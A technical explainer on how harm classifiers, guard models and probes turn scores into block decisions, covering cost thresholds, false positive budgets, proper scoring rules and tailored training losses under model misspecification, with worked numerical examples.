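# Training harm classifiers for the decision threshold at which they will be deployed

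## How does a harm score become a decision?

A harm classifier is a model that scores how likely content is to break a harm policy, such as a rule against threats or against instructions for making weapons. Newspapers and social networks run these classifiers on users' posts, and AI companies run them on chatbot prompts and replies. Some are moderation models built for posts and images. Others are guard models, which are language models that check the prompts and replies of another language model. A third type, probes, are small classifiers that take a language model's internal state as input. All of them output a score, and someone has to choose the decision threshold, the score above which the system acts.

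A simple classifier turns a reader's comment on a newspaper site into features, such as a count for each word. It multiplies each feature by a weight learned from labelled comments and adds up the results. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then converts the sum z into a score between 0 and 1, so a sum of 2 becomes a score of 0.88. The software around the model determines what happens to a comment with that score. The Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* documents Talk, an older commenting system with a default threshold of 0.8. A commenter whose text scored higher got a warning and a chance to rewrite it. The new version appeared on the page if it scored below 0.8 and otherwise went to a human moderator. Talk took its scores from Google's Perspective API, which will close after December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

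Newer classifiers mostly differ in their features. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that check prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests for help with cyberattacks. Their features are activations, the numbers that Gemini already computes as it processes a prompt, and the last steps are again a logistic function and a threshold. Other services return one score per type of harm. In an example from OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, a still from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which the service flags, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it does not. The guide advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies rather than block content automatically, so a children's app may block an image that scores 0.86 while a film archive allows it.

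### Two kinds of error

Any imperfect threshold lets through some harmful items or flags some harmless ones. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the system flags, and recall is the share of harmful items that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Plotting recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Each threshold corresponds to one point on the curve, called the operating point.

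Changing the threshold moves a classifier to a different point on its ROC curve but does not change the curve. The manual of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, makes this point in *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*. Getting more recall at the same false positive rate requires different scores, and therefore a different model or different training.

Neither rate measures precision, the share of flagged items that are really harmful. Precision depends heavily on how common harm is. Suppose 1,000 out of 1,000,000 messages are harmful, and a classifier can run at either of two operating points.

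| | 1% false positive rate, 90% recall | 0.1% false positive rate, 60% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages flagged | 900 | 600 |
| Harmful messages missed | 100 | 400 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 9,990 | 999 |
| Precision | about 8% | about 38% |

At the looser setting, a false positive rate of 1% across 999,000 harmless messages produces about 10,000 false flags, so eleven out of twelve flags are wrong. This is why researchers working on harm classifiers focus so much on the far left of the ROC curve, where false positive rates are well below 1%. It is also why summary measures can mislead. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), for example, reports the area under the precision-recall curve for each type of harm, with 0.875 for violence and 0.637 for threatening harassment. This measure averages over all thresholds, so a developer who has picked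 one cannot use it to work out how much harm will get through.

### The cost threshold

Which of the two operating points is better depends on what the mistakes cost. Counting a correct decision as zero, let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative:

| | Item is harmful | Item is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Block | 0 | C_FP |
| Do not block | C_FN | 0 |

Write p(x) for the true probability that an item with features x is harmful. Blocking the item is a mistake with probability 1 − p(x), so its expected cost is (1 − p(x)) · C_FP. Leaving the item alone has an expected cost of p(x) · C_FN. Blocking is cheaper when

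(1 − p(x)) · C_FP < p(x) · C_FN,

and solving for p(x) gives

p(x) > c, where c = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

This c is the cost threshold, the probability of harm at which acting and not acting have the same expected cost. If a wrongful block costs 1 and a missed harm costs 9, then c = 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. An item with a 10% chance of being harmful has an expected cost of 0.9 whether the platform blocks it or leaves it alone. At 20%, the expected cost is 1.8 for leaving it alone and 0.8 for blocking it, so the platform should block it even though it has an 80% chance of being harmless.

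Economists and computer scientists both arrived at this calculation. Granger and Pesaran (2000), in *Economic and statistical measures of forecast accuracy*, used a problem with two states and two actions to argue that economists should tie the evaluation of forecasts more closely to the decisions that depend on them, as meteorologists already did. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) is the standard reference for machine learning, and it shows that the decision depends on a single number even though the table has four entries. Adding the same amount to every entry, such as the price of running the classifier, doesn't change the decision, and neither does converting the entries to another currency. The formula requires that each mistake be worse than the corresponding correct decision. If blocking a harmless message were no worse than allowing it, the best policy would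 be to block everything.

The costs can also differ from item to item. In Elkan's example of credit card fraud, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of the payment, so the bank can be right to refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate.

If a wrongful block counts as 1 and a missed harm as 9, the looser setting's errors on the million messages add up to 10,890 (9,990 for wrongful blocks and 900 for missed harms). The stricter setting's errors add up to 4,599 (999 and 3,600), and with the filter off the total would be 9,000. The looser setting is therefore worse than no filter, even though it catches nine out of ten harmful messages. Going from the stricter setting to the looser one catches 300 more harmful messages but blocks 8,991 more harmless ones, about 30 for each extra catch, so it is worthwhile only if a missed harm is at least about 30 times as bad as a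 wrongful block.

In practice, the platform does not know p(x) and has only the classifier's estimate, q(x). Blocking whenever q(x) exceeds c makes sense if the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies, so 30% of the items scored 0.3 are harmful. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, proved that cutting calibrated scores at c gives the best decisions possible from the scores alone. But many classifiers are not calibrated, and modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. If only 10% of the items scored 0.3 are harmful, and the true frequency rises with the score, a platform with c = 0.1 should set its decision threshold at 0.3. The cost threshold is a true probability, while the decision threshold is a point on the classifier's own scale, which can shift. OpenAI warns that policies built on its moderation scores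 may need recalibration as it upgrades the model.

### False positive budgets

It is hard to quantify the harm of a missed death threat or an answered question about nerve agents. Many operators instead set a false positive budget, an upper limit on the false positive rate, and accept whatever recall they get within it. Staffing often determines the limit. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a test of models that sort suspicious web requests for security analysts, sets thresholds for budgets of 5%, 1% and 0.1%, because analysts may be unable to review 5% of the benign traffic. *ML-Powered LDAP Reconnaissance Detection using Weak Supervision* (2026), on software that detects intruders scouting a company's network directory, sets its budget as a count, fewer than one false alarm per customer per day on average, and picks the threshold with the highest recall within it. In one round of development,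 that threshold gave 57% recall on the validation data.

AI companies use budgets too. Anthropic guards its Claude models with classifiers that block jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for several of these classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial. Both percentages are shares of all traffic, including harmful requests, so the false positive rate is lower than the share flagged for any classifier that does better than chance.

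Setting a threshold this way requires no harmful examples. *FEND* (2026), a paper on distinguishing human from synthetic voices on phone calls, describes a method that scores N harmless items, sorts the scores, and, for a budget b, uses the (b × N)-th highest score as the threshold. With 1,000 harmless items and a budget of 1%, that is the tenth highest score. A strict budget requires many harmless items. *FEND* had 1,324 human clips in its test set, so a budget of 0.5% would allow only about six false positives. That is too few to measure the rate accurately, so the paper reports no budget below 1%. *Escalate or Close* had 73,491 benign requests for setting its thresholds, but even with that many, a threshold for a 0.1% budget depends on the 73 highest scores. A threshold that meets the budget on one sample can still exceed it on new traffic, unless the method of choosing it allows for sampling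 error.

When a decision combines several detectors, they also need to share one budget. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting fraud against AI agents that spend money, sets a single budget on the combined score. Seven of its detectors, each with its own budget of 10%, would together send 47% of cases to review.

The two ways of choosing a threshold can give different results when the traffic changes. Suppose a coordinated campaign raises the number of harmful messages from 1,000 to 10,000 in a million. The harmless messages look the same as before, so a threshold set for a 0.1% budget stays where it is. But moving from the stricter setting to the looser one now catches 3,000 more harmful messages and wrongly blocks 8,910 more harmless ones, or about three wrongful blocks for each extra catch instead of 30. If a wrongful block costs 1 and a missed harmful message costs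 9, the looser setting is now better. A platform that works from c would move towards it if it updated its probabilities for the new share of harmful messages (Elkan gives a formula for this). A fixed budget therefore implies a cost for missed harm that changes with the traffic.

The same arithmetic helps in interpreting the weights that developers publish. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold for their Gemini probes by minimising a weighted average of error rates. False positives on ordinary traffic got a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false positives on harmless security questions that resemble attacks 2. These weights apply to rates, and ordinary prompts vastly outnumber attacks. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, a single missed attack would count about 100 times as much as a single false positive on ordinary traffic, even though the weight for missed attacks is ten times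 smaller.

### Train first, choose the threshold later

Developers usually choose the threshold after training, whether they base it on how bad each mistake is or on a budget. They first fit the model with log loss (cross-entropy), which is −ln q(x) for a harmful item and −ln(1 − q(x)) for a harmless one. A harmful message scored 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one scored 0.1 adds 2.30. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss. The developers then leave the model as it is and pick a threshold, preferably on data not used in training, since scikit-learn's documentation warns that reusing the training data risks overfitting. Kramár and colleagues worked in this order, and used neither the 50 nor the 5 in the loss on which they trained their probes. If nobody picks a threshold, scikit-learn's classifiers use 0.5, which is right only when both kinds of mistake are equally bad.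 In an insurance example in its manual, the best threshold was around 0.02.

There are good reasons to separate training from the choice of threshold. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is lowest when the model reports the true probability. A model that reached q(x) = p(x) would work equally well at every threshold, so nobody would need to know the costs in advance. For the methods common at the time, Elkan recommended training on the data as they are and then working out the best decision from the probabilities. Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out that when costs change, a platform that only adjusts its scores or its threshold need not retrain the model, which matters if the model is expensive to train or belongs to another company.

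The weak point is the condition q(x) = p(x). Suppose that messages containing "kill" but not "process" are harmful half the time, and that all others are harmful 1% of the time, including programmers' questions about how to kill a process. Consider a logistic model with one weight per word and no term for pairs of words. Among messages without "kill", the word "process" makes no difference to the probability of harm, so a model that gets those messages right must give "process" a weight of zero. If it also gives 50% to messages with "kill" alone, it must give 50% to messages with both words. No choice of weights gets all four groups right, and more data would not help. This is called misspecification, meaning that no setting of the model's parameters reproduces p(x). A linear probe has the same limitation with respect to its own features. It is harder to say how much misspecification affects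 a large fine-tuned language model.

The training loss determines where a misspecified model is wrong. Elliott and Lieli (2010), in *Predicting Binary Outcomes*, based their argument against what they called the "two step approach" on this. A decision only requires an estimate to fall on the correct side of the threshold c. If c = 0.1, scoring an item at 0.6 when its true probability is 0.9 doesn't change the decision, but scoring it at 0.05 when the true probability is 0.15 lets through something the platform should have blocked. Log loss is in effect a weighted average of decision losses over all possible thresholds, so it penalizes both errors, and minimizing it may reduce accuracy near 0.1 to improve it near 0.9. Elliott and Lieli reported that including the decision loss in the estimation can yield large gains when the model is misspecified. In their simulations, the ordinary method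 did better when the model was correct.

A platform usually knows its threshold, or at least its budget, before it trains a classifier. Does it lose anything by ignoring this during training, and if so, does it lose enough to justify building a classifier for one threshold?

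## Why does a misspecified model have no single best probability estimate?

Suppose a platform receives two equally common kinds of message. The first kind is harmful 30% of the time and the second 40% of the time. A classifier has one feature, x, which equals 1 for the first kind and 2 for the second, and one adjustable weight, θ. Its estimate of the probability of harm is q(x) = θx, so it has to score the second kind twice as high as the first. No value of θ produces both 0.30 and 0.40, so the model is misspecified.

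The Brier score is the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, counting harmful as 1 and harmless as 0. Its expected value for an item is (q − p)² plus p(1 − p), and the second part doesn't depend on the model. With unlimited data, training on the Brier score therefore means minimizing

(θ − 0.30)² + (2θ − 0.40)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives 5θ = 1.1, so θ = 0.22. The scores are 0.22 for the first kind, which is too low, and 0.44 for the second, which is too high.

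Suppose two platforms use these scores. The first considers a missed harm three times as bad as a wrongful block, so its cost threshold is c = 0.25. It should block both kinds, but it lets the first kind through because that kind's score of 0.22 is below 0.25. The second platform has c = 0.42 and should block neither kind, but it blocks the second because 0.44 is above 0.42. To make the right decisions, the first platform needs θ above 0.25, and the second needs 2θ to be at most 0.42, which means θ of at most 0.21. No θ satisfies both, whatever loss the developers train on.

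With θ = 0.22, decisions about the first kind are wrong for every c from 0.22 up to 0.30, and decisions about the second kind are wrong for every c from 0.40 up to 0.44. All other platforms decide correctly. Raising θ shrinks the first range and stretches the second twice as fast. Every platform has some θ that would make all its decisions correct, but a platform with c = 0.29 needs θ above 0.29, and one with c = 0.40 needs θ to be 0.20 or less. (Here each platform could also keep θ = 0.22 and move its decision threshold, because the scores at least rank the two kinds correctly.)

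### Training losses as averages over thresholds

The θ that training produces depends on how the loss treats different thresholds. With the weights on the two mistakes scaled to add up to 1, a platform that blocks whenever q > c gives weight c to a false positive and 1 − c to a false negative.

This decision loss is a proper scoring rule but not a strictly proper one, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains. The true probability minimizes the expected loss, but so does any other estimate on the same side of c. Under a strictly proper rule, only the true probability minimizes the expected loss.

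Now take many platforms with different cost thresholds, give each threshold a weight w(c), and add up their losses for one item with score q. If the item is harmless, every platform with c below q wrongly blocks it, and the total is

∫₀^q c · w(c) dc.

If the item is harmful, every platform with c at or above q lets it through, and the total is

∫_q¹ (1 − c) · w(c) dc.

With the weight w(c) = 1/[c(1 − c)], the second integral simplifies to ∫_q¹ dc/c = −ln q and the first to −ln(1 − q), which are the two terms of log loss. A constant weight of 2 gives (1 − q)² for a harmful item and q² for a harmless one, which is the Brier score.

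Schervish (1989), in *A general method for comparing probability assessors*, proved that essentially every proper scoring rule is a weighted average of this kind. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, trace a version for smooth rules to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966). So anyone who trains on a proper scoring rule has chosen a set of weights, even if unintentionally. The table lists the weights for some common rules, up to a constant factor. The spherical score is an older rule from research on subjective probability, and boosting loss comes from a method that builds a classifier by adding up many small ones.

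| Scoring rule | Weight w(c) | Weight at c = 0.1, relative to 0.5 | Weight at c = 0.9, relative to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 1/[c(1 − c)] | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Brier | constant | 1 | 1 |
| Spherical | (1 − 2c + 2c²)^(−3/2) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Boosting | [c(1 − c)]^(−3/2) | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Asymmetric, low thresholds | 1/c | 5 | 0.6 |
| Asymmetric, high thresholds | 1/(1 − c) | 0.6 | 5 |

Log loss weights each threshold c by 1/[c(1 − c)], which grows without limit near 0 and 1. It gives about as much weight to the thresholds between 0.01 and 0.1 as to those between 0.1 and 0.5. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a paper on combining probability forecasts, checked the formula numerically. It measured how far a simple average of forecasts fell short of an ideal forecaster, both with the log score and by adding up the extra decision costs across thresholds with this weight. Both calculations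 gave 0.0891 bits per round.

The same integral gives the regret from an error in a probability. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, only platforms with c between p and q decide wrongly, and each loses |c − p|. The regret is therefore the integral of |c − p| · w(c) between p and q. *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (Sharma, 2026) uses this form. For small errors, the regret is roughly ½ · w(p) · (q − p)². Under log loss, a small error at p = 0.01 therefore produces about 25 times as much regret as an error of the same size at p = 0.5, while under the Brier score the two errors produce the same regret.

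### Whose decisions does log loss serve?

In *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification*, Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger (2016) interpret w(c) as describing the people who will use a forecast. In their example, a fisherman with c = 0.25 and a restaurant owner with c = 0.75 both hear that the chance of a storm is 50%. The fisherman stays ashore, while the restaurant owner still brings in the full staff. A forecaster who trains on a rule with more weight at low c gives priority to the fisherman's decision.

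The first four rules in the table are symmetric around 0.5. In moderation, they give equal weight to a platform that considers a missed threat nine times as bad as a wrongful block and one that takes the opposite view. Elliott and colleagues see no obvious reason why this should be appropriate in general. It seems especially odd for a classifier of dangerous requests, whose users mostly agree on which error is worse.

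Training on log loss is the same as maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. Johnstone (2011) pointed out in *Economic Interpretation of Probabilities Estimated by Maximum Likelihood or Score* that, of all the probabilities a given model could have produced, the maximum likelihood ones earn the highest betting return on the training data for an investor with log utility. Such an investor values every doubling of their wealth equally.

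Suppose the market puts the chance of "harmful" at m, so each dollar bet on it pays 1/m dollars. An investor with log utility who believes the chance is q bets a share q of their wealth on "harmful" and the rest on "harmless". Their wealth is multiplied by q/m if the item is harmful and by (1 − q)/(1 − m) if it isn't. The logs of these multipliers are ln q − ln m and ln(1 − q) − ln(1 − m). The model affects only ln q and ln(1 − q), which are log loss with the sign reversed, so minimizing log loss maximizes the investor's total log wealth.

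Other investors would want different probabilities from the same model. Johnstone notes that a very risk-averse person, who bets small fractions of their wealth, may need a much bolder forecast to benefit as much as a more risk-tolerant one. Content moderators don't place bets, and log loss is popular mainly because it is easy to optimize and is efficient when the model is right. Neither fact is a reason to think that its weights match a particular platform's costs.

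### Why the weights matter only under misspecification

If some θ gives q(x) = p(x) for every item, the weights don't affect which probabilities training converges to. That θ lets every platform make the best decision on every item, so it minimizes each platform's expected loss and any weighted sum of those losses. A strictly proper rule puts some weight on every range of thresholds, so any other set of probabilities would raise at least one platform's expected loss. As the training data grow, the average loss on the data approaches the expected loss, and log loss, the Brier score and all other strictly proper rules lead to the same probabilities. They still differ in how much data they need. The usual argument for log loss is that maximum likelihood is efficient when the model is correct.

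If no θ reproduces p(x), this argument fails at the first step. Each item taken alone would still have its lowest expected loss at q(x) = p(x), but the items share parameters, and improving one estimate can make another worse. The weights determine the exchange rate. In the example with two kinds of message, the best θ for a rule with weights w(c) satisfies

w(θ) · (θ − 0.30) + 2 · w(2θ) · (2θ − 0.40) = 0.

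The first term is negative as long as the model underestimates the first kind, and the second is positive as long as it overestimates the second kind. Changing the weights changes where they balance:

| Training loss | θ | Scores for the two kinds | Thresholds with a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1/(1 − c) | 0.215 | 0.215 and 0.431 | 0.215–0.300 and 0.400–0.431 |
| Brier | 0.220 | 0.220 and 0.440 | 0.220–0.300 and 0.400–0.440 |
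| Log loss | 0.226 | 0.226 and 0.452 | 0.226–0.300 and 0.400–0.452 |
| Weight 1/c | 0.233 | 0.233 and 0.467 | 0.233–0.300 and 0.400–0.467 |

None of the four compromises works for either platform. Even the rule with weight 1/c, which favors low thresholds, does not reach the 0.25 that the first platform needs. Buja and colleagues state the general result that the lowest weighted loss a single fit can reach is never below the weighted sum of the lowest losses that separate fits for each threshold could reach. With a misspecified model, it can be well above that sum.

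### Tailored scoring rules

A platform that knows its c can choose a rule with most of its weight near c. Buja and colleagues call this tailoring. Their weights have the shape of the Beta distribution,

w(c) = c^(α−1) · (1 − c)^(β−1).

Setting α = β = 0 gives log loss, and α = β = 1 gives the Brier score. To tailor the rule to a threshold, a developer picks positive α and β so that α/(α + β) equals that threshold. A larger α + β concentrates the weight more tightly around the threshold.

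A mild version for the first platform, with α = 1 and β = 3, gives θ = 0.234, which is still below the threshold of 0.25. With α = 3 and β = 9, θ rises to 0.273, the scores become 0.27 and 0.55, and the platform correctly blocks both kinds. The second score has moved from 0.44 to 0.55, further from the true probability of 0.40, but this doesn't change the platform's decision because both values are well above 0.25. For the second platform, α = 21 and β = 29 give θ = 0.200 and scores of 0.20 and 0.40, so it blocks neither kind. Its estimate for the first kind is now further from the true 0.30, but this doesn't change its decision about that kind either.

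Putting all the weight exactly on c would make the rule the decision loss, which Buja and colleagues consider too unstable for fitting models. This loss changes only when some item's score crosses the threshold, so most small changes to the parameters have no effect on it and don't show which way to adjust them. Spreading the weight over a range also helps because platforms rarely know their costs exactly. Buja and colleagues suggest choosing how concentrated the weight should be by cross-validation, which tests several values on data not used in the fit.

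In 2003, Hand and Vinciotti proposed giving extra weight during fitting to items with estimates near the threshold. Buja and colleagues showed that this amounts to minimizing a tailored scoring rule, and they recreated Hand and Vinciotti's artificial example, which has 4,000 points spread evenly over a square. The true probability rises around one corner of the square and depends only on a point's angle from that corner. The lines where it equals 0.3 and 0.5 are therefore straight but point in different directions. In a logistic model with one weight per coordinate, lines of equal probability are always parallel. Training the model on log loss gave a 0.3 line roughly parallel to the true 0.5 line, while training it on a rule tailored to 0.3 gave a line close to the true 0.3 line. Moving the threshold would not have fixed the log-loss fit, because that shifts the line without changing its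 direction.

The result on real data was more modest. Buja and colleagues used medical records of 724 Pima Indian women to predict diabetes. They split the records at random 400 times, training on 80% and testing on 20%. They used ordinary logistic regression for half of the splits and a rule tailored to high thresholds for the other half. The tailored rule had clearly lower costs at c = 0.95. At 0.90 its advantage was of borderline statistical significance, and at 0.50 it did slightly worse. The theory predicts this pattern, but it appeared clearly at only one of the four thresholds they tested, the extreme value of 0.95.

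Tailoring also makes optimization harder. Log loss with a logistic function is convex in the model's weights, so a downhill search can't get stuck in a local minimum. Within the Beta family, convexity requires both α and β to be between −1 and 0. Even the Brier score falls outside this range, as does every rule tailored to a threshold in the way just described. Buja and colleagues argue that losing convexity often does less damage than one might fear, particularly if the fitted probabilities are flatter than the true ones. Replacing the logistic function with one that matches the loss restores convexity for a linear model.

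*Tailoring Strictly Proper Scoring Rules for Downstream Tasks* (Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2026) takes this second route for a problem in causal inference. Researchers who estimate a treatment's effect from observational data often divide by the estimated probability that a person received it, so an error in a probability near 0 can ruin the result. Plaud and colleagues worked out how sensitive the final estimate is to errors at each probability and used that sensitivity as the weight. This weight grows like 1/p³ near 0, compared with 1/p for log loss. On causal inference benchmarks, their loss consistently beat standard likelihood-based training. The task has no cutoff, so the result doesn't carry over directly to blocking messages, but it suggests that matching the loss to its use can improve results with modern models such as neural networks. *Proper scoring rules for estimation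 and forecast evaluation*, a 2025 review, places tailored rules in a wider family of weighted scores, which forecasters also use for dangerous weather and financial risk.

### How much do the fits differ?

In their 2015 working paper, Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger measured the effect in four simulated cases. In each, the true log-odds of a positive outcome, ln[p/(1 − p)], is a curved function of a single feature x. The model is logistic with log-odds θx, a straight line through zero, so it is misspecified in all four cases. They fitted θ with each of six scoring rules on a million simulated observations per case, enough to make random error negligible.

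| Case | True log-odds | Range of x | Log loss | Brier | Spherical | Boosting | Weight 1/c | Weight 1/(1 − c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5x + 0.2x³ | −2.5 to 2.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 2 | −0.5x + 0.2x² | −2.5 to 2.5 | −0.44 | −0.44 | −0.44 | −0.43 | −0.33 | −0.64 |
| 3 | −0.5x + 0.2x³ | −1 to 4 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| 4 | √x | 0 to 10 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.41 |

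In case 1 the model is badly wrong, yet the choice of rule hardly matters. Elliott and colleagues proved why for log loss and the rule with weight 1/c. Their proof requires the true probabilities and the model to be symmetric, so that p(x) = 1 − p(−x), and the feature's distribution to be symmetric around zero. The model's over- and underestimates must also balance out on each side of zero. Under these conditions, a platform with threshold c is in the same position as one with threshold 1 − c, so moving weight from one to the other changes nothing. The weights 1/c and 1/(1 − c) add up to 1/[c(1 − c)], the weight in log loss, so all three rules agree.

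A harm classifier can't rely on this result. Under these conditions, an item with probability 0.7 always has an equally common counterpart with probability 0.3, so exactly half of all items must be positive. Harmful messages are normally much rarer than that.

In case 2, the feature is still symmetric but the true probabilities are not, and only the two asymmetric rules give noticeably different results from log loss. Case 3 uses the same formula for the true probabilities as case 1 but a lopsided range of x, and θ varies from 0.45 to 0.68 depending on the training loss. So the choice of training loss can have little effect on a model in one population and a large effect in another, even if the relationship between the feature and the outcome stays the same.

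The choice of scoring rule matters to a platform only if it changes the platform's decisions. Elliott and colleagues calculated how often each rule leads to a different decision from log loss at thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9. In case 1, this never happened. In case 2, the asymmetric rules led to different decisions on about 5% of items at a threshold of c = 0.6 and 12% at c = 0.7. In cases 3 and 4, even symmetric rules led to different decisions, on up to about 15% and 17.5% of items respectively, although the differences could be small at c = 0.6.

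Case 4 shows how each rule favors some users. The fitted values of θ imply that at c = 0.9, log loss leads to a wrong decision for about 3% of items and the spherical score for about 14%. At c = 0.7, the rates are about 13% for log loss and 6% for the spherical score. Log loss puts more weight on extreme thresholds, and the spherical score puts more on those in the middle. Similarly, in case 2 the rule with weight 1/c gave more correct decisions for thresholds between 0.2 and 0.4, and the rule with weight 1/(1 − c) did so for thresholds between 0.6 and 0.8.

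These differences are large, but the model has only one parameter and the true relationship is strongly curved, so they show what can happen rather than what is typical. Unusual losses can also give noisier estimates, which is hard to see with a million observations, so Elliott and colleagues repeated the exercise with only 120 per fit. For users who judge forecasts by a rule other than log loss, they compared training on that same rule with training on log loss. Training on the same rule won more than half the time in 13 of the 20 comparisons. It did best in case 3, where it won 75% to 82% of the time for the Brier score, the spherical score and the rule with weight 1/c. In case 4 it won about half the time, because estimates from the Brier score varied more than three times as much as those from log loss, which cancelled the benefit of training on the matching rule.

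Sharma found smaller effects in a simulation with two features and 1,500 training examples. When the logistic model was correct, log loss had the lowest average regret over a range of thresholds. When the true relationship included a wave and an interaction that the model could not represent, the Brier score's regret was only about 4% lower than that of log loss. Changing the loss therefore removed very little of the regret caused by misspecification, which had multiplied the regret of log loss by more than 60. However, all the losses tested spread their weight widely across thresholds, so a loss aimed at a single threshold might have gained more at that threshold.

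### A limit of the model, not of probabilities

The true p(x) would serve every platform, whatever its costs. But a misspecified model cannot produce p(x), so training has to choose among the estimates it can produce, and platforms with different costs may need different ones. *On Misspecification in Prediction Problems and Robustness via Improper Learning* (2021) proves a related limit for several common losses. It shows that misspecification can hurt any method that returns a member of the model's own family, so doing better requires a predictor outside the family.

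A richer model also reduces the conflict. In the opening example, adding a constant term would let the classifier output exactly 0.30 and 0.40, and the choice of loss would no longer matter. Buja and colleagues expect tailoring to help most with rigid models, such as linear ones, and less with flexible ones. Among harm classifiers, a linear probe on a few activations is therefore a more promising candidate for tailoring than a large fine-tuned guard model, provided that the guard model has enough data to use its flexibility.

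A platform with a single cost threshold c might try to estimate directly which items have a probability of harm above c, because this can be much easier to get right than the probability itself.

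## Can a decision rule be estimated without estimating probabilities?

To decide whether to block a message, a platform needs to know whether p(x) is above c, but not by how much. Elliott and Lieli based a training method, maximum utility estimation, on this fact. It scores a candidate rule only by the decisions the rule makes on the training data.

Let the rule block a message when h(x, θ) is above zero, where h can be any function with adjustable parameters θ. Write y = 1 for a harmful message and y = 0 for a harmless one. If the costs are the same for all messages, training looks for the θ that maximizes

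the sum of (y − c) over all training messages that the rule blocks.

With c = 0.1, a rule's score rises by 0.9 for each harmful message it blocks and falls by 0.1 for each harmless one. Messages it lets through don't change the score. A rule that blocks 5 harmful and 20 harmless messages scores 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. One that blocks 8 harmful and 60 harmless messages scores 7.2 − 6 = 1.2, because the 3 extra harmful messages add 2.7 while the 40 extra harmless ones subtract 4.

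Every harmful message a rule misses is a false negative, so maximizing this sum is the same as minimizing c times the false positives plus (1 − c) times the false negatives. That is the decision loss for a single threshold, which Buja and colleagues considered too unstable for fitting models.

When costs vary between messages, as they do between payments in Elkan's fraud example, Elliott and Lieli multiply each term by b(x), the sum of the two error costs for that message, and let c depend on x too. If the model can get every decision right, b(x) makes no difference in large samples. Otherwise, b(x) affects which mistakes the model makes.

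The method extends the maximum score estimator, which Charles Manski introduced in 1975. Manski's version has c = 0.5, equal stakes and a weighted sum of features for h, so it selects the weights that predict the most training labels correctly. Elliott and Lieli allow other values of c, unequal stakes and more flexible functions. They prove that, as the data grow, the utility of the estimated rule approaches the highest utility that any θ in the model can achieve, even if the model is misspecified.

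### Why only the crossing points matter

Suppose messages are spread evenly along a feature x from 0 to 4. The true probability of harm is 0.02 below x = 1, 0.30 between 1 and 2, 0.05 between 2 and 3, and 0.60 above 3. It crosses the threshold c = 0.1 three times, and the platform should block messages with x between 1 and 2 or above 3.

The cubic h(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) is positive in exactly those two ranges, so it gets every decision right. But it gives almost no information about probabilities. If we read 0.1 + h(x) as an estimate of p(x), the estimate is −5.9 at x = 0 and 6.1 at x = 4. Putting a cubic inside a logistic function would keep the estimates between 0 and 1, but no such curve can reproduce the sudden jumps in p(x). The cubic is therefore a correctly specified model of the decision, even though it is misspecified as a model of the probability.

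With one feature, a polynomial of degree d can change sign up to d times, so a developer needs to know roughly how many times p(x) crosses c, but not the shape of p(x) between crossings. If harm becomes steadily more likely as x rises, p(x) crosses c at most once, and a straight line is enough.

In the example, a straight line can't make the right decision at every x because it changes sign only once. The best it can do is block everything above x = 1, including the group between 2 and 3, which should be allowed. This mistake adds little loss because p(x) for that group is 0.05, close to the decision threshold of 0.1. Compared with blocking nothing, the line achieves 93% of the reduction in loss from wrong decisions that perfect knowledge of p(x) would allow.

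### Elliott and Lieli's simulations

Elliott and Lieli used the same scale in their simulations, with never acting at 0% and acting on the true p(x) at 100%. They compared maximum utility estimation with maximum likelihood (training on log loss) followed by a cut at c.

In their first design, the true log-odds are −0.5x + 0.2x³, the curve from case 1 in the previous section, with x spread evenly between −2.5 and 2.5. They trained on 75 observations, tested on 5,000 new ones and repeated this 500 times. The cost threshold was either 0.5 or a line rising gently with x, and p(x) crosses each three times. A cubic logistic model is correct here. A linear one is misspecified, but a standard statistical test at the 5% level rejected it in only about a third of the samples.

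The second design has two features, 500 training observations and c = 0.75. No logistic model of a polynomial in the features matches p(x) exactly, but a cubic one can still get every decision right. In one version all items have equal stakes, and in the other the stakes are three times as high in the middle of the range. The table shows the share of attainable utility achieved on new data.

| Method | First design, c = 0.5 | First design, c rising with x | Second design, equal stakes | Second design, unequal stakes |
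|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, linear | 37% | 12% | 60% | 30% |
| Maximum utility, linear | 50% | 32% | 71% | 57% |
| Maximum likelihood, cubic | 73% | 67% | 60% | 34% |
| Maximum utility, cubic | 67% | 61% | 81% | 72% |
| Kernel regression | 49% | 35% | 75% | 59% |

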